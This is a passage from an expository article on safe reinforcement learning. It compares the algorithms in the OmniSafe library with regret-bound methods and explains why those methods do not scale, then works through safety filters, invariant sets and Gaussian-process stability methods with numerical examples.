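| Approach | Algorithms in OmniSafe, 2023 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian methods | TRPO-Lag, PPO-Lag, SAC-Lag, DDPG-Lag, TD3-Lag, TRPO-PID, CPPO-PID, PDO, RCPO | 9 |
| Other constrained or penalized policy updates | CPO, PCPO, CUP, FOCOPS, CRPO, IPO, P3O | 7 |
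| Methods that learn a model of the environment | SafeLOOP, CCEPETS, RCEPETS, LA-MBDA, CAPPETS, SMBPO, MBPPO-Lag | 7 |
| Learning from recorded data | BCQ-Lag, C-CRR, VAE-BC, COptiDICE | 4 |
| Methods that alter the MDP | Early termination, Sauté RL and Simmer, each in a PPO and a TRPO version | 6 |

The 33 algorithms come from 24 papers. Two of these papers are in the set of nine. One is CPO, and the other is the PID Lagrangian paper, the source of TRPO-PID and CPPO-PID. The regret papers, the Gaussian process papers and shielding are not among the 24. Judging by their titles, none of the other 22 papers is a regret analysis.

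| Paper | Approach | In OmniSafe, 2023? | Main text of Wendl and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, 2020 | Regret theory | No | Not mentioned |
| Ding and colleagues, 2021 | Regret theory | No | Cited, not run |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Regret theory | No | Not mentioned |
| Bura and colleagues, 2021 | Regret theory | No | Cited, not run |
| Turchetta and colleagues, 2016 | Gaussian processes | No | Cited, not run |
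| Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017 | Gaussian processes | No | Cited, assumptions reused |
| Alshiekh and colleagues, 2018 | Formal methods | No | Not mentioned |
| Achiam and colleagues, 2017 | Deep RL | Yes | Cited, not run |
| Stooke and colleagues, 2020 | Deep RL | Yes | Not mentioned |

It helps to have more than one measure. In the last row, for example, the 2026 paper doesn't mention the PID Lagrangian method, but the library has two versions of it.

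The Lagrangian method appears so often partly because it can be added to almost any RL algorithm, which then trains on reward minus weighted cost. Three of the nine Lagrangian entries (SAC-Lag, DDPG-Lag and TD3-Lag) are general-purpose algorithms with a cost term added, as is BCQ-Lag among the methods for recorded data. Sauté RL is also easy to add. Ji and colleagues say that switching from an ordinary CMDP to the Sauté version means replacing one component, which converts between the environment and the algorithm.

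Several algorithms in the library come with theorems. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) proves that its Lagrangian method, RCPO, converges. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) proves limits on how far each PCPO update can exceed the constraint and how much reward it can lose. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) derives an approximate bound on the worst violation during training for its algorithm, FOCOPS, and recommends it as simple to implement. Counting CRPO, at least four of the 24 papers include theorems.

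Unlike the theorems for most regret algorithms, those for PCPO and FOCOPS describe what happens when an algorithm adjusts a policy's parameters, which deep RL software already does at every step. PCPO and FOCOPS also have published results on simulated control tasks, which a programmer can try to reproduce. Ji and colleagues checked OmniSafe's versions of algorithms against the results in the original papers, using Safety Gym (the benchmark by Ray and colleagues) and a set of simulated walking and running robots. This kind of check isn't possible when a paper contains only a regret bound, because there is no learning curve to compare against.

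### Same researchers, different fates

Differences in researchers' fame or programming skill could also explain which papers made it into the library. A few researchers have some papers in the library and others outside it, so comparing those papers gives a rough check on this explanation.

OmniSafe leaves out Krause's two Gaussian process papers but includes LA-MBDA, a deep RL algorithm that Krause published with As and others in 2022. It also leaves out the shielding paper, which Ufuk Topcu co-wrote, but includes CCEPETS, which comes from a paper Topcu wrote with Min Wen in the same year as the shielding paper. The papers differ in age and in many other ways, so these two cases prove little by themselves, but they make it harder to attribute the whole pattern to reputation.

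Public code also only partly explains which algorithms later researchers reuse and compare against. It makes an algorithm easier to add to a library, because the library's developers can check their version against an existing program, as they could with CPO. But SafeMDP also has public code, and it is neither in OmniSafe nor among the baselines of the 2026 paper.

The four missing regret papers were old enough to be included. All of them were public by 2021, and nine of the 24 sources date from 2022.

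Personal connections may have a small effect on which algorithms a library includes. Three of OmniSafe's authors also co-wrote the paper behind CUP, one of its 33 algorithms. There is nothing improper about that, but it means that inclusion in a library isn't always evidence of outside interest. Inclusion isn't evidence of use either, because OmniSafe's list records what its developers programmed, and some of the 33 may have had hardly any users.

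### What a deep RL library leaves out

OmniSafe's developers designed it for training neural networks on simulated robots, where positions and speeds vary continuously. A tabular algorithm can't run on those tasks unless someone first divides the positions and speeds into a finite grid. The absence of regret algorithms from OmniSafe therefore shows only that they haven't reached deep RL researchers, and other people may still use them. SafeOpt, the method for tuning a system's settings, has its own Python package, and a list of deep RL libraries wouldn't show whether engineers install it.

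Shielding is the clearest case of a method that later researchers have reused. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding Under Partial Observability* (2023) combines shields with current deep RL algorithms and tests them extensively on tasks where the agent can't see the full state and rewards are rare. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a more scalable method with strict guarantees, for cases where the designer knows the part of the MDP that matters for safety. Both papers keep the idea of a shield but change how it works, so a search for experiments that ran the 2018 shielding algorithm exactly as published could miss both.

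## Why are algorithms with regret guarantees hard to run beyond small problems?

Wendl and colleagues left the tabular regret algorithms out of their experiments because scaling them up takes too much computation. These algorithms solve a large optimization problem before every episode, and they may also need millions or billions of episodes before their guarantees become informative. Both the computation and the number of episodes grow quickly with the size of the problem because the algorithms keep a separate estimate for every state, action and time step.

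### One episode of OptCMDP

We can apply OptCMDP, the first of Efroni and colleagues' four algorithms, to the robot beside the cliff. The theory requires episodes of a fixed length, so each one lasts $H = 20$ steps (the horizon), and a robot that reaches the goal early waits there. There are $S = 38$ states, including the goal, and $A = 4$ actions. The algorithm starts with the states, the actions and the cost limit $d$, but not where each move leads or what it earns.

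For every time step $h$, state $s$ and action $a$, the algorithm keeps a count $n_h(s,a)$ of how often the robot took that action in that state at that step. Before each episode, it averages over those visits to estimate the reward $\hat r$, the cost $\hat c$ and the probability of each possible next state. Keeping a separate count for each time step means the algorithm needs more data. Efroni and colleagues allow the environment to behave differently from one step to the next, so what the robot learns about a state at step 3 doesn't count towards the same state at step 4.

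Each estimate gets an error bar. For rewards and costs, its half-width is about

$$\beta_h(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{L}{n_h(s,a)}}$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic term that grows slowly with the size of the problem. Four times as many visits make the bar half as wide. The error bars for the transition probabilities work in a similar way, but are narrower where the estimated probability is close to 0 or 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the true values lie inside their error bars throughout learning.

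The algorithm then replaces each estimate with the most favourable value inside its error bar. It uses $\hat r + \beta$ for the reward and $\hat c - \beta$ for the cost, and picks the most favourable transition probabilities. A move the robot has never tried therefore looks both rewarding and harmless, so the robot has a reason to try it. Optimism about cost matters for the proof because it keeps the best policy within the apparent limit, so the algorithm never rules that policy out. On the cliff, it also means that the robot will sometimes step over the edge while exploring. Each fall narrows an error bar and makes the same move look less attractive.

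The last stage is planning. In an ordinary MDP, a program can work backwards from the final step and choose the best action in each state. A cost limit breaks this method, because how much risk the robot can afford in one cell depends on the risks it takes elsewhere. OptCMDP instead looks for the probabilities $q_h(s,a)$ that the robot is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. If the transition probabilities were known, the problem would be

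$$\max_{q \ge 0}\; \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,\big(\hat r_h + \beta_h\big)(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,\big(\hat c_h - \beta_h\big)(s,a) \le d$$

together with equations that allow the robot to be in a cell only if it started there or moved there. Everything is linear in $q$, so this is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. Dividing $q_h(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability of choosing $a$ there. The solution can therefore include a coin toss when the best policy needs one.

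The robot follows the resulting policy for one episode, the algorithm adds 20 observations to its records, and the whole procedure starts again.

### The size of the linear programme

The programme above has one unknown for every combination of state, action and time step, or $SAH = 3{,}040$ on the cliff. OptCMDP has to choose the transition probabilities as well, so its unknowns are the probabilities, at each time step, of being in state $s$, taking action $a$ and ending up in state $s'$. There are $S^2AH = 115{,}520$ of these, with a similar number of constraints. Modern software can handle a linear programme of this size, but OptCMDP has to solve one before every episode.

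Doubling the number of states quadruples the number of unknowns, and real machines have many states. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and speed. Dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10,000 states, and with four actions and 100 steps the programme has 40 billion unknowns. A robot arm with seven joints has an angle and a speed for each joint. Dividing each of those 14 quantities into just ten intervals gives 100 trillion states.

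Efroni and colleagues also propose a smaller version, OptCMDP-bonus, with $SAH$ unknowns, or 4 million for the pendulum. It plans as if the estimated transition probabilities were correct and compensates for their errors by adding a larger bonus to the reward and subtracting a larger amount from the cost. They expect even a programme of this size to require too much computation when there are very many states.

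### How many episodes before the guarantee says anything?

For OptCMDP, Efroni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Regret}(K) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{S N H^4 K} \;+\; \big(\sqrt{N} + H\big)H^2 S A$$

where $N$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action, and $\lesssim$ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The same bound holds for constraint violation. In both cases it applies to the strict measure, in which a good episode can't make up for a bad one.

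The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so an episode can't lose more than $H$, and $K$ episodes can't lose more than $HK$. A bound above $HK$ is therefore true of every algorithm, including one that never learns. The first term of the bound drops below $HK$ only when

$$K > S N H^2$$

| | Small problem | Larger problem |
|---|---|---|
| States, $S$ | 25 | 10,000 |
| Possible next states, $N$ | 5 | 10 |
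| Horizon, $H$ | 20 | 100 |
| Unknowns in OptCMDP's programme, with four actions | 50,000 | 40 billion |
| Episodes until the first term is below the worst possible regret | 50,000 | 1 billion |
| Episodes until it is a tenth of the worst possible regret | 5 million | 100 billion |

If each step takes a tenth of a second, 50,000 episodes of the small problem take 28 hours, while a billion episodes of the larger one take 317 years.

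The episode counts in the table are too low because they leave out the second term of the bound, which is about 890,000 for the small problem with four actions. Including it raises the first threshold from 50,000 episodes to about 123,000. The first term as printed also omits the number of actions, although a lemma in the proof includes it under the square root. If it belongs there, every episode count in the table would be four times as large with four actions.

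OptCMDP-bonus has a much worse regret bound. The bound's second term is $S^2H^4A(NH+S)$, which is 50 billion for the small problem, so the bound is uninformative for the first 2.5 billion episodes. The linear programme shrinks from 50,000 unknowns to 2,000, but the guarantee takes about 20,000 times as many episodes to become useful. In an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can cut off estimated values that are impossibly good. Efroni and colleagues attribute the worse bound to not finding a way to do this inside a linear programme, which they left as an open problem.

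OptCMDP may need fewer than a billion episodes to learn, because an upper bound has to cover the hardest CMDP of a given size, and the proof adds up worst cases that may rarely occur together. Müller and colleagues cite known lower bounds for the $\sqrt{K}$ rate, which mean that no algorithm can beat that rate on every problem, but the factors multiplying $\sqrt{K}$ in the upper bound could still be far too large. Finding out how fast OptCMDP learns requires running it on problems of increasing size, and the paper that introduced it contains no experiments.

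### Waiting on the safe route

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, is still optimistic about reward. Its main change is to add the error bar to the estimated cost instead of subtracting it, which makes untried moves look dangerous. The algorithm accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within the limit even under these pessimistic estimates, so every policy it uses is within the limit with high probability.

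At first, there may be too little data for any policy to pass this test. The algorithm therefore repeats the safe policy it was given until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost $c^0$ and the limit $d$. It then starts to consider other policies, and those close to the safe one qualify first.

The robot's waiting time can be calculated by hand from the rule. Suppose the safe policy is the route one row above the edge, where the robot always moves as intended and never falls, so $c^0 = 0$. The limit is 0.05 falls per crossing, so the pessimistic estimate has to drop below 0.025. At each of the 20 steps, the published formula adds $(1+SH)\beta = 761\beta$ to the estimated cost, or $15{,}220\beta$ for the whole crossing. With $\delta$ at 1%, this total takes about 18 trillion crossings to fall below 0.025. A simulator running a million crossings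 a second would need about seven months, all spent on a route that the designer already knew was safe.

This figure follows from the algorithm's instructions, whereas the thresholds for OptCMDP come from an upper bound that might be loose.

Most of the delay comes from the factor of 761, which allows for the probabilities of all 38 next states being wrong by the full width of the error bar, and for each error being as bad as falling at every step. If the agent made 182 crossings without a fall, that would give 99% confidence that this one route leads to a fall less than 2.5% of the time. OptPess-LP needs many more, partly because the same estimates must hold throughout the run and later be used to judge other policies.

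A programmer could divide the bonus by 1,000, which would cut the wait by a factor of a million, to about 18 million crossings. The robot might well stay safe, but the theorem would no longer apply, so somebody would have to test the safety of this practical variant.

Pessimism can also exclude the best policy, so Liu and colleagues enlarge the bonus on reward to compensate. For the robot, this means multiplying $\beta$ by about 1.2 million. The bonus for an action then exceeds the largest reward the robot could really earn until it has taken that action about 70 trillion times in the same state and at the same time step. Even after leaving the safe route, the robot would for a long time choose its path mainly by how little data it had on each action.

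Efroni and colleagues had already noticed the practical problem in related algorithms for "conservative exploration", which follow a safe baseline policy to build up a budget for trying new actions. In their view, these algorithms have strong guarantees but perform poorly in practice because they are too cautious.

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for cases where the designer knows that a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost, but doesn't know the policy. The algorithm tightens the cost limit at first and relaxes it as data accumulates. It breaks the original limit in early episodes, but the total violation stays below a constant, however long the run. On the cliff, with $\delta$ at 1%, the constant in the proof is of the order of $10^{18}$, so the guarantee is of little use in a run of ordinary length. The main text of their paper reports no experiments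 with either algorithm.

Some of this caution is unavoidable. The waiting time for OptPess-LP grows with the inverse square of the safety margin $d - c^0$ when the margin is small, so halving the margin quadruples the wait. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an algorithm's total violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$, its regret bound must depend on such a margin. (The paper's "hard constraints" limit expected cost, so they are weaker than the hard guarantees that rule out unsafe states.) It also cites a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can respect the limit in every episode with high probability and still have regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This is true even of bandit problems, which have only one state.

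Stradi and colleagues argue that a safe policy is usually available in practice, since many systems have a "do-nothing" option. That is plausible for a recommendation system that can show nothing, but less so for a drone in flight. Before each episode, their algorithm for this case makes a weighted random choice between the known safe policy and a less conservative one. They also let the losses change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, and suggest that this makes the method suitable for many more applications. But the method still keeps estimates for every state and action, so the added generality doesn't help with large problems.

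### Cheaper updates and cancelled violations

Lagrangian methods avoid the linear programme. With a fixed weight on cost, the CMDP becomes an ordinary MDP, which a program can again solve by working backwards from the last step. The third algorithm that Efroni and colleagues analyse does this before each episode. The fourth needs even less computation because it only evaluates the current policy and then shifts some probability towards the actions that look better.

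Efroni and colleagues consider these two algorithms better suited to practical use, but could prove only the weaker kind of guarantee for them. The swinging robot satisfies that guarantee even though it breaks the limit in half of its episodes.

Müller and colleagues damp the swings in two ways. They give the robot a small extra reward for acting randomly, which discourages it from switching completely from one route to the other. They also pull the weight on cost back towards zero at each update. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out an upper limit on the weight, the new rule is

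$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; (1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k + \eta\,(C(\pi_k) - d)\}$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the damping. With $\tau = 0$, this is the ordinary Lagrangian update.

Damping also changes the algorithm's goal slightly, so the policy settles on the best one for the changed goal. The damping strength $\tau$ has to be small to keep that goal close to the original, and the proof sets it to $K^{-1/7}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes. A damping strength of 0.01 therefore corresponds to a run of $10^{14}$ episodes.

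The resulting theorem limits both strong regret and strong violation to about $K^{0.93}$. From the parameters in the proof, the exact exponent appears to be 13/14. Average regret then shrinks like $K^{-1/14}$, so halving it takes $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at the square-root rate.

Müller and colleagues also use such rates to bound the number of bad episodes. If total violation is at most $K^{\alpha}$, then at most $K^{\alpha}/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed the cost limit by $\varepsilon$ or more. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and we want fewer than a tenth of the episodes to be that bad. Ignoring constants, the square-root rate guarantees this after 10,000 episodes, and the 13/14 rate after $10^{28}$.

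OptCMDP already had the square-root rate for the strict measure in 2020, so the slower rate came from avoiding the linear programme. Müller and colleagues describe two other attempts to get a strict guarantee without one. They say that their own earlier method was not efficient enough and that a method by Ghosh and colleagues had a running time that grows exponentially. Later in 2024, Stradi and three colleagues in Milan closed the gap with an efficient Lagrangian method, proving that its strong regret and strong violation both grow like $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithms. This removes the factor of 16,000, but the method is still tabular.

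Müller and colleagues tested their algorithm on a randomly generated CMDP with five states, five actions, five steps and one constraint. They made rewarding actions less safe, because if reward and safety didn't conflict, the algorithms could easily satisfy the constraint and nothing would make them oscillate. They tried six settings for each algorithm, reported the best, and averaged the regret over five runs.

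The undamped algorithms kept swinging in and out of the safe range. Changing the learning rate affected how fast they swung but not how far. The damped versions settled down and had lower strong regret, but the undamped versions had lower weak regret.

Müller and colleagues chose their settings by trial, because with the settings from their theorem the benefit of damping would have taken too many episodes to appear. They saw better regret than the theory suggests. The experiment is good evidence that damping works on a small problem, and it suggests that the bound is loose, but it doesn't show how the algorithm behaves as problems grow.

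The comparison also left out OptCMDP, which has the stronger guarantee. Computation can explain why nobody runs OptCMDP on a humanoid robot, but it can't explain this omission. For this five-state CMDP, OptCMDP's linear programme would have only 625 unknowns, which an ordinary laptop can handle easily.

### Sharing experience between states

Learning with a table uses data inefficiently, because the algorithm learns nothing about a cell from visiting the one next to it. *Linear function approximation* lets the algorithm apply what it learns in one state to others. The designer describes each situation with $d_f$ numbers, called features, such as the distance from the edge or the slipperiness of the floor. The theory assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, so the algorithm only has to learn the weights. A table is the special case with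 a separate feature for every entry.

Ding and colleagues used this approach in their 2021 paper, one of the four regret papers followed above. Liu and colleagues report that its bounds on regret and violation are of order $d_f H^3\sqrt{K}$, where $d_f$ is the number of features, and that the same analysis for a table gives $H^3\sqrt{S^2AK}$. For the larger problem above, with four actions, the tabular bound drops below the worst possible regret after 40 quadrillion episodes. The feature-based bound, with ten features, does so after 10 billion.

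That is a huge reduction, and the new threshold doesn't depend on the number of states. But it still grows with the fourth power of the horizon, and 10 billion episodes is far more than any robot could complete. As before, the actual algorithm may learn much faster than the bound guarantees.

The linear assumption is the bigger difficulty. Somebody has to supply features that make it true, and it is hard to see what those would be for a camera image or a walking robot. If the assumption is only roughly right, the algorithm computes its error bars around the wrong model, and more data won't necessarily fix the error.

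Deep RL researchers use neural networks partly because they learn their own features. The proofs above don't apply to neural networks, for two main reasons.

One difficulty is computing valid error bars. For a table, a standard statistical inequality gives the width of the bar after $n$ visits, and a similar formula works for a weighted sum of known features. For a large trained network, no equally dependable formula gives how wrong a prediction could be in a situation outside the training data. Training on one state also changes the predictions for others, so the number of visits is much less informative about the remaining error. Without valid error bars, optimism no longer ensures that the algorithm keeps considering the best policy, and pessimism no longer ensures safety.

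Planning is the other obstacle. The solver for a linear programme can find the best solution and confirm that nothing better exists. Deep RL algorithms usually rely on policy gradient methods, which improve a policy through many small adjustments to the network and can stop at a policy that is only better than its close neighbours. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe these methods as standard practice in a growing number of fields, partly because they combine easily with neural networks. Until recently, theorists knew little about whether the methods reach the best policy. Chi and colleagues attribute the recent progress on this question to proofs tailored to highly structured classes of models, and that progress is for RL without any safety constraint.

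The theorists acknowledge these limits. Müller and colleagues list function approximation as one of the extensions they hope to see, and Liu and colleagues suggest applying their mix of optimism and pessimism to algorithms that don't build a model of the environment.

Some newer work keeps guarantees of this kind on larger problems. The proof for SOOPER, the 2026 algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, relies on a cautious starting policy and on assumptions about the robot's behaviour, rather than on a separate count for every state. An engineer would have to justify those assumptions before running the robot.

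## What must an engineer already know before a safety guarantee holds?

Methods with hard guarantees avoid the main obstacles that regret algorithms face. They can use neural networks to control continuous systems, and they keep the agent safe from the first step rather than only after a billion episodes. In exchange, an engineer has to describe how the system can behave before learning starts, and find a set of states in which it can always remain. Some other methods need only a partial description, and a few rely on a person to answer questions, but all these methods need information that the agent can't safely learn on its own.

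### Checking one action at a time

Krasowski and colleagues describe hard-guarantee methods in terms of a *safety function*. It takes a state $s$ and a proposed action $a$, and gives one of two answers:

$$\varphi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is verified safe in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function may return 0 for a safe action, because some safe actions are too hard to verify, but it must never approve an action that could lead to harm.

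Suppose a small robot car is driving at $v$ metres per second towards a wall $x$ metres away. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² or brake at up to 4 m/s², and it chooses a new acceleration every half second.

It isn't enough to check that the car will still be short of the wall after the next half second. A car doing 8 m/s with 7 metres to go would pass that test, but it needs 8 metres to stop, so the crash is already unavoidable. Braking from speed $v$ takes $v^2/8$ metres, and the car can avoid the wall only if

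$$x \ge \frac{v^2}{8}$$

The states that satisfy this condition form a *control invariant set*, meaning that from every state in the set, some action keeps the car inside it. The safety function allows any action that leads to another state in the set.

The car is moving at 6 m/s, 8 metres from the wall. If it accelerates at $a$ for half a second, its speed will be $6 + a/2$ m/s and it will be $5 - a/8$ metres from the wall. The condition then holds only if $a$ is at most about 0.56 m/s², so the car may brake, hold its speed or accelerate very gently.

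If the car is inside the set and takes an approved action, it is still inside the set half a second later, and full braking can still keep it safe. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the guarantee holds however badly the learning algorithm chooses, and nobody has to prove anything about the neural network.

### Replacing, projecting and masking

If the agent selects the full 2 m/s² in this state, the filter has to intervene. Krasowski and colleagues sort the possible interventions into three types.

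*Action replacement* substitutes a safe action that may be unrelated to the requested one. For example, the filter could brake as hard as possible or pick at random from the safe range of −4 to 0.56.

*Action projection* finds the safe action closest to the requested one, which here is 0.56. This usually requires solving a small optimization problem at every step.

*Action masking* prevents the agent from requesting an unsafe action. With a short list of actions, the program can simply cross out the unsafe ones. With a continuous range, it can rescale the agent's full range of −4 to 2 m/s² to fit within the safe range, but this changes safe requests too, so a request to hold a steady speed becomes braking at about 1 m/s². Krasowski and colleagues proposed a continuous version of this kind, but it requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. For the car, that would leave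 only −2.56 to 0.56 m/s² and rule out hard braking. On the edge of the invariant set, full braking is the only safe action, so no safe range has the required centre.

### What happens if the floor is wet?

Suppose a wet floor limits the car's braking to 3 m/s², but the filter is still set for 4. It lets the car accelerate at 0.56 m/s². Half a second later the car is doing 6.28 m/s, 4.93 metres from the wall, and on this floor it needs 6.57 metres to stop. Even at full braking, it hits the wall at about 3 m/s, although the filter allowed every action.

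A faulty sensor can do the same. If the speedometer shows 6 m/s when the true speed is 6.5 m/s, the same acceleration leads to a crash on a dry floor. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a provably safe system also needs verified perception, with measurement errors that stay within known bounds.

The engineer can protect the car by assuming from the start that it can brake at no more than 3 m/s². The filter then makes it brake at 0.92 m/s² or more in the state where it could previously accelerate. This is safe on both floors but needlessly slow on the dry one. Krasowski and colleagues call a model that covers the worst case *conformant*. Such a model can be much simpler than the machine if it allows for the difference between them. Engineers can compare the model with recordings of the real machine, but this only shows that it covers what has happened so far.

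### Which method learned best?

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types of correction on two control tasks. One was balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod that tips over unless a motor holds it up. The other was steadying a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. They used five learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN, and a continuous and a discrete version of PPO) and ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

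The unfiltered agents broke the safety limits during training and kept doing so after their performance levelled off. The filtered agents never broke them, but the benchmark tested them only where a correct model was available. The team had the equations for both machines and drew the random disturbances from the range that the safety function allowed for.

On the quadrotor, action replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least often. Projection was harder to use because small rounding errors sometimes left its optimization problem without a solution, so the program needed a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a suitable formulation. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened helped both replacement and projection, and both then did better than the average of the unfiltered algorithms. The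 filtered agents learned about as fast as the unfiltered ones, or faster.

Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that two small stabilization tasks can't show which method is best in general. But their results are evidence against the idea that people avoid safety filters because the filters make learning worse.

The expert work required is a more likely reason that so few of these algorithms are implemented. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on provably safe RL, but few applied it to high-dimensional nonlinear systems or in the real world. They list the need for verification expertise among the obstacles. A programmer can add a Lagrangian algorithm to a library once and run it on any task with a cost signal, whereas a safety filter needs a new model and a new invariant set for each machine. This may be one reason OmniSafe contains no shields.

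### Finding the invariant set for a larger machine

The car's invariant set can be written as one short formula because the car has only two state variables and one way to stop. For most machines, a computer has to find the set numerically. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a general method for doing this, divides the state space into a grid and works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the machine cannot avoid them. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues describe the method as infeasible beyond four variables.

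Other methods avoid the grid by describing the set with simple shapes. For most such shapes, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but the shapes may fit the true set badly, which makes the filter too cautious. Krasowski and colleagues used this approach for their quadrotor, but converting the set into a list of flat boundaries would take too much computation for much larger systems. The shields that Alshiekh and colleagues build from temporal logic have a similar problem, because construction time grows exponentially with the number of discrete states.

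In the most recent work, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) test whether the machine's current state is in the set without computing the set itself. Their program simulates a *backup policy* for a short time ahead. The current state is in the set if the backup would bring the machine into a small region that an engineer has certified, without breaking a safety limit on the way. For the car, the backup would be full braking, and the certified region would be standing still.

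The backup policy can be an unverified neural network. If it is poor, more of the simulations fail and the agent is more restricted, but the guarantee still holds. Yun and colleagues first train a backup to reach the certified region quickly from as many states as possible, then train the main policy with a projection step that allows only actions that keep the backup available.

The method was tested on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. The drone's task was to fly a vertical loop that peaked half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling, so it had to leave the loop to stay safe.

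| Method | Flights that stayed below the ceiling | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues' method, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |
| The same method, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Ordinary RL with a heavy penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Lagrangian method | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

Each row covers 10,000 flights by policies from ten training runs. Adding the projection step only after training also kept every flight safe, but the drone followed the path 41–45% less accurately than when it had trained with the step.

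With the heavy penalty, the worst violation was 4 millimetres, and the agent needed no model for a filter. An engineer who can tolerate an occasional small violation might reasonably choose it over the method with a proof. However, the test provides little evidence about situations outside those 10,000 flights, whereas the theorem covers every starting state from which the backup works.

Yun and colleagues can handle ten state variables, far more than a grid can, but their guarantee still requires a model, either equations that predict the machine's motion exactly or a simulator that the program can differentiate. They leave uncertain dynamics and tests on real hardware to future work.

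### Learning the model safely

An engineer who knows the machine only roughly could let the agent improve the model as it goes. Berkenkamp and colleagues did this in their 2017 paper. They split the machine's behaviour into a part the engineer can write down and an unknown error. A Gaussian process estimates the error from measurements and gives an error bar for each prediction.

Safety here means stability, which is proved with a Lyapunov function $v$. This function assigns every state a height, with the goal at the bottom. If a policy takes the machine downhill from every state below a certain height, a machine that starts below that height stays below it and eventually reaches the goal. The states below that height are a *region of attraction*, which serves the same purpose as the car's invariant set.

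A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks the points of a grid. At each point $x$, it requires

$$u_n(x, \pi(x)) < v(x) - L\tau$$

where $u_n$ is the greatest height the machine could plausibly reach at the next step, after $n$ measurements. The term $L\tau$ is a safety margin for the states between grid points. The grid spacing is $\tau$, and $L$ limits how abruptly anything can change from one state to a nearby one. The engineer has to supply the smoothness constants that go into $L$. If they are too small, two neighbouring grid points can both pass the test with an unstable state between them.

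The algorithm then takes measurements where it is most uncertain, without leaving the region of attraction. These measurements shrink the error bars, so more grid points pass and the region grows. The algorithm also needs an initial policy that is already stable close to the goal.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum. They gave the algorithm a model with too low a mass and no friction, and a starting policy that worked only near the upright position. After 50 measurements, the stable region was much larger, the policy (a small neural network) performed far better, and the pendulum had never fallen.

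They ran a practical variant of the algorithm. Finding the policy with the largest stable region is intractable, so they improved the policy by gradient descent and then measured its stable region. They say this keeps the safety guarantee but loses the guarantee that the algorithm explores everything it safely can. They also found the theoretical error bars too wide for efficient learning and fixed their width at two standard deviations. They say the guarantee then applies to each state separately instead of to all states at once. This weakens the guarantee because the argument about going downhill needs every state in the region to pass.

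Berkenkamp and colleagues published their code, so a lack of code can't explain why OmniSafe leaves the algorithm out or why Wendl and colleagues cite the paper without running the algorithm. Halving the spacing of the algorithm's grid multiplies the number of points by 4 for a pendulum, which has two state variables, but by 1,024 for a machine with ten. Berkenkamp and colleagues noted this problem and suggested making the grid finer only where necessary. A new user would also have to find smoothness constants and a starting policy for their own machine without help from the published code.

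Later work from the same group replaced the grid with planning. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) predict the machine's path with error bars and require every plan to end in a known safe set. They again experimented on small systems, a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) still uses a Gaussian process, but assumes somebody provides a backup policy and its invariant set.

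### Could an algorithm do without prior knowledge?

No algorithm can learn everything it needs by itself if some mistakes are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must press one of two buttons. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell them apart in advance.

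Suppose the good button gives a reward of 1 per step for $T$ steps and the bad one gives 0. An agent that presses the left button with probability $p$ loses $(1-p)T$ on average if the left button is good, and $pT$ if the right button is good. In at least one case, its average loss is at least half the possible reward. More data can't help, because the agent observes nothing useful until after it has chosen.

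Berkenkamp et al. and Yun et al. make similar points about their own settings, so it is unfair to criticize an algorithm merely for needing prior knowledge. But the argument shows only that the agent needs some information about which button to press, which could be much less than a complete model of the machine. It doesn't justify any particular list of requirements.

Plaut and colleagues distinguish three ways to obtain a guarantee. The first is to assume that the agent can recover from any error. Most regret theory does this by assuming that the agent returns to the start after each episode. The second is to give the agent knowledge in advance, such as a model, a safety rule or the known safe policy that some tabular algorithms use. The third is to let the agent ask for help.

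### Asking a mentor

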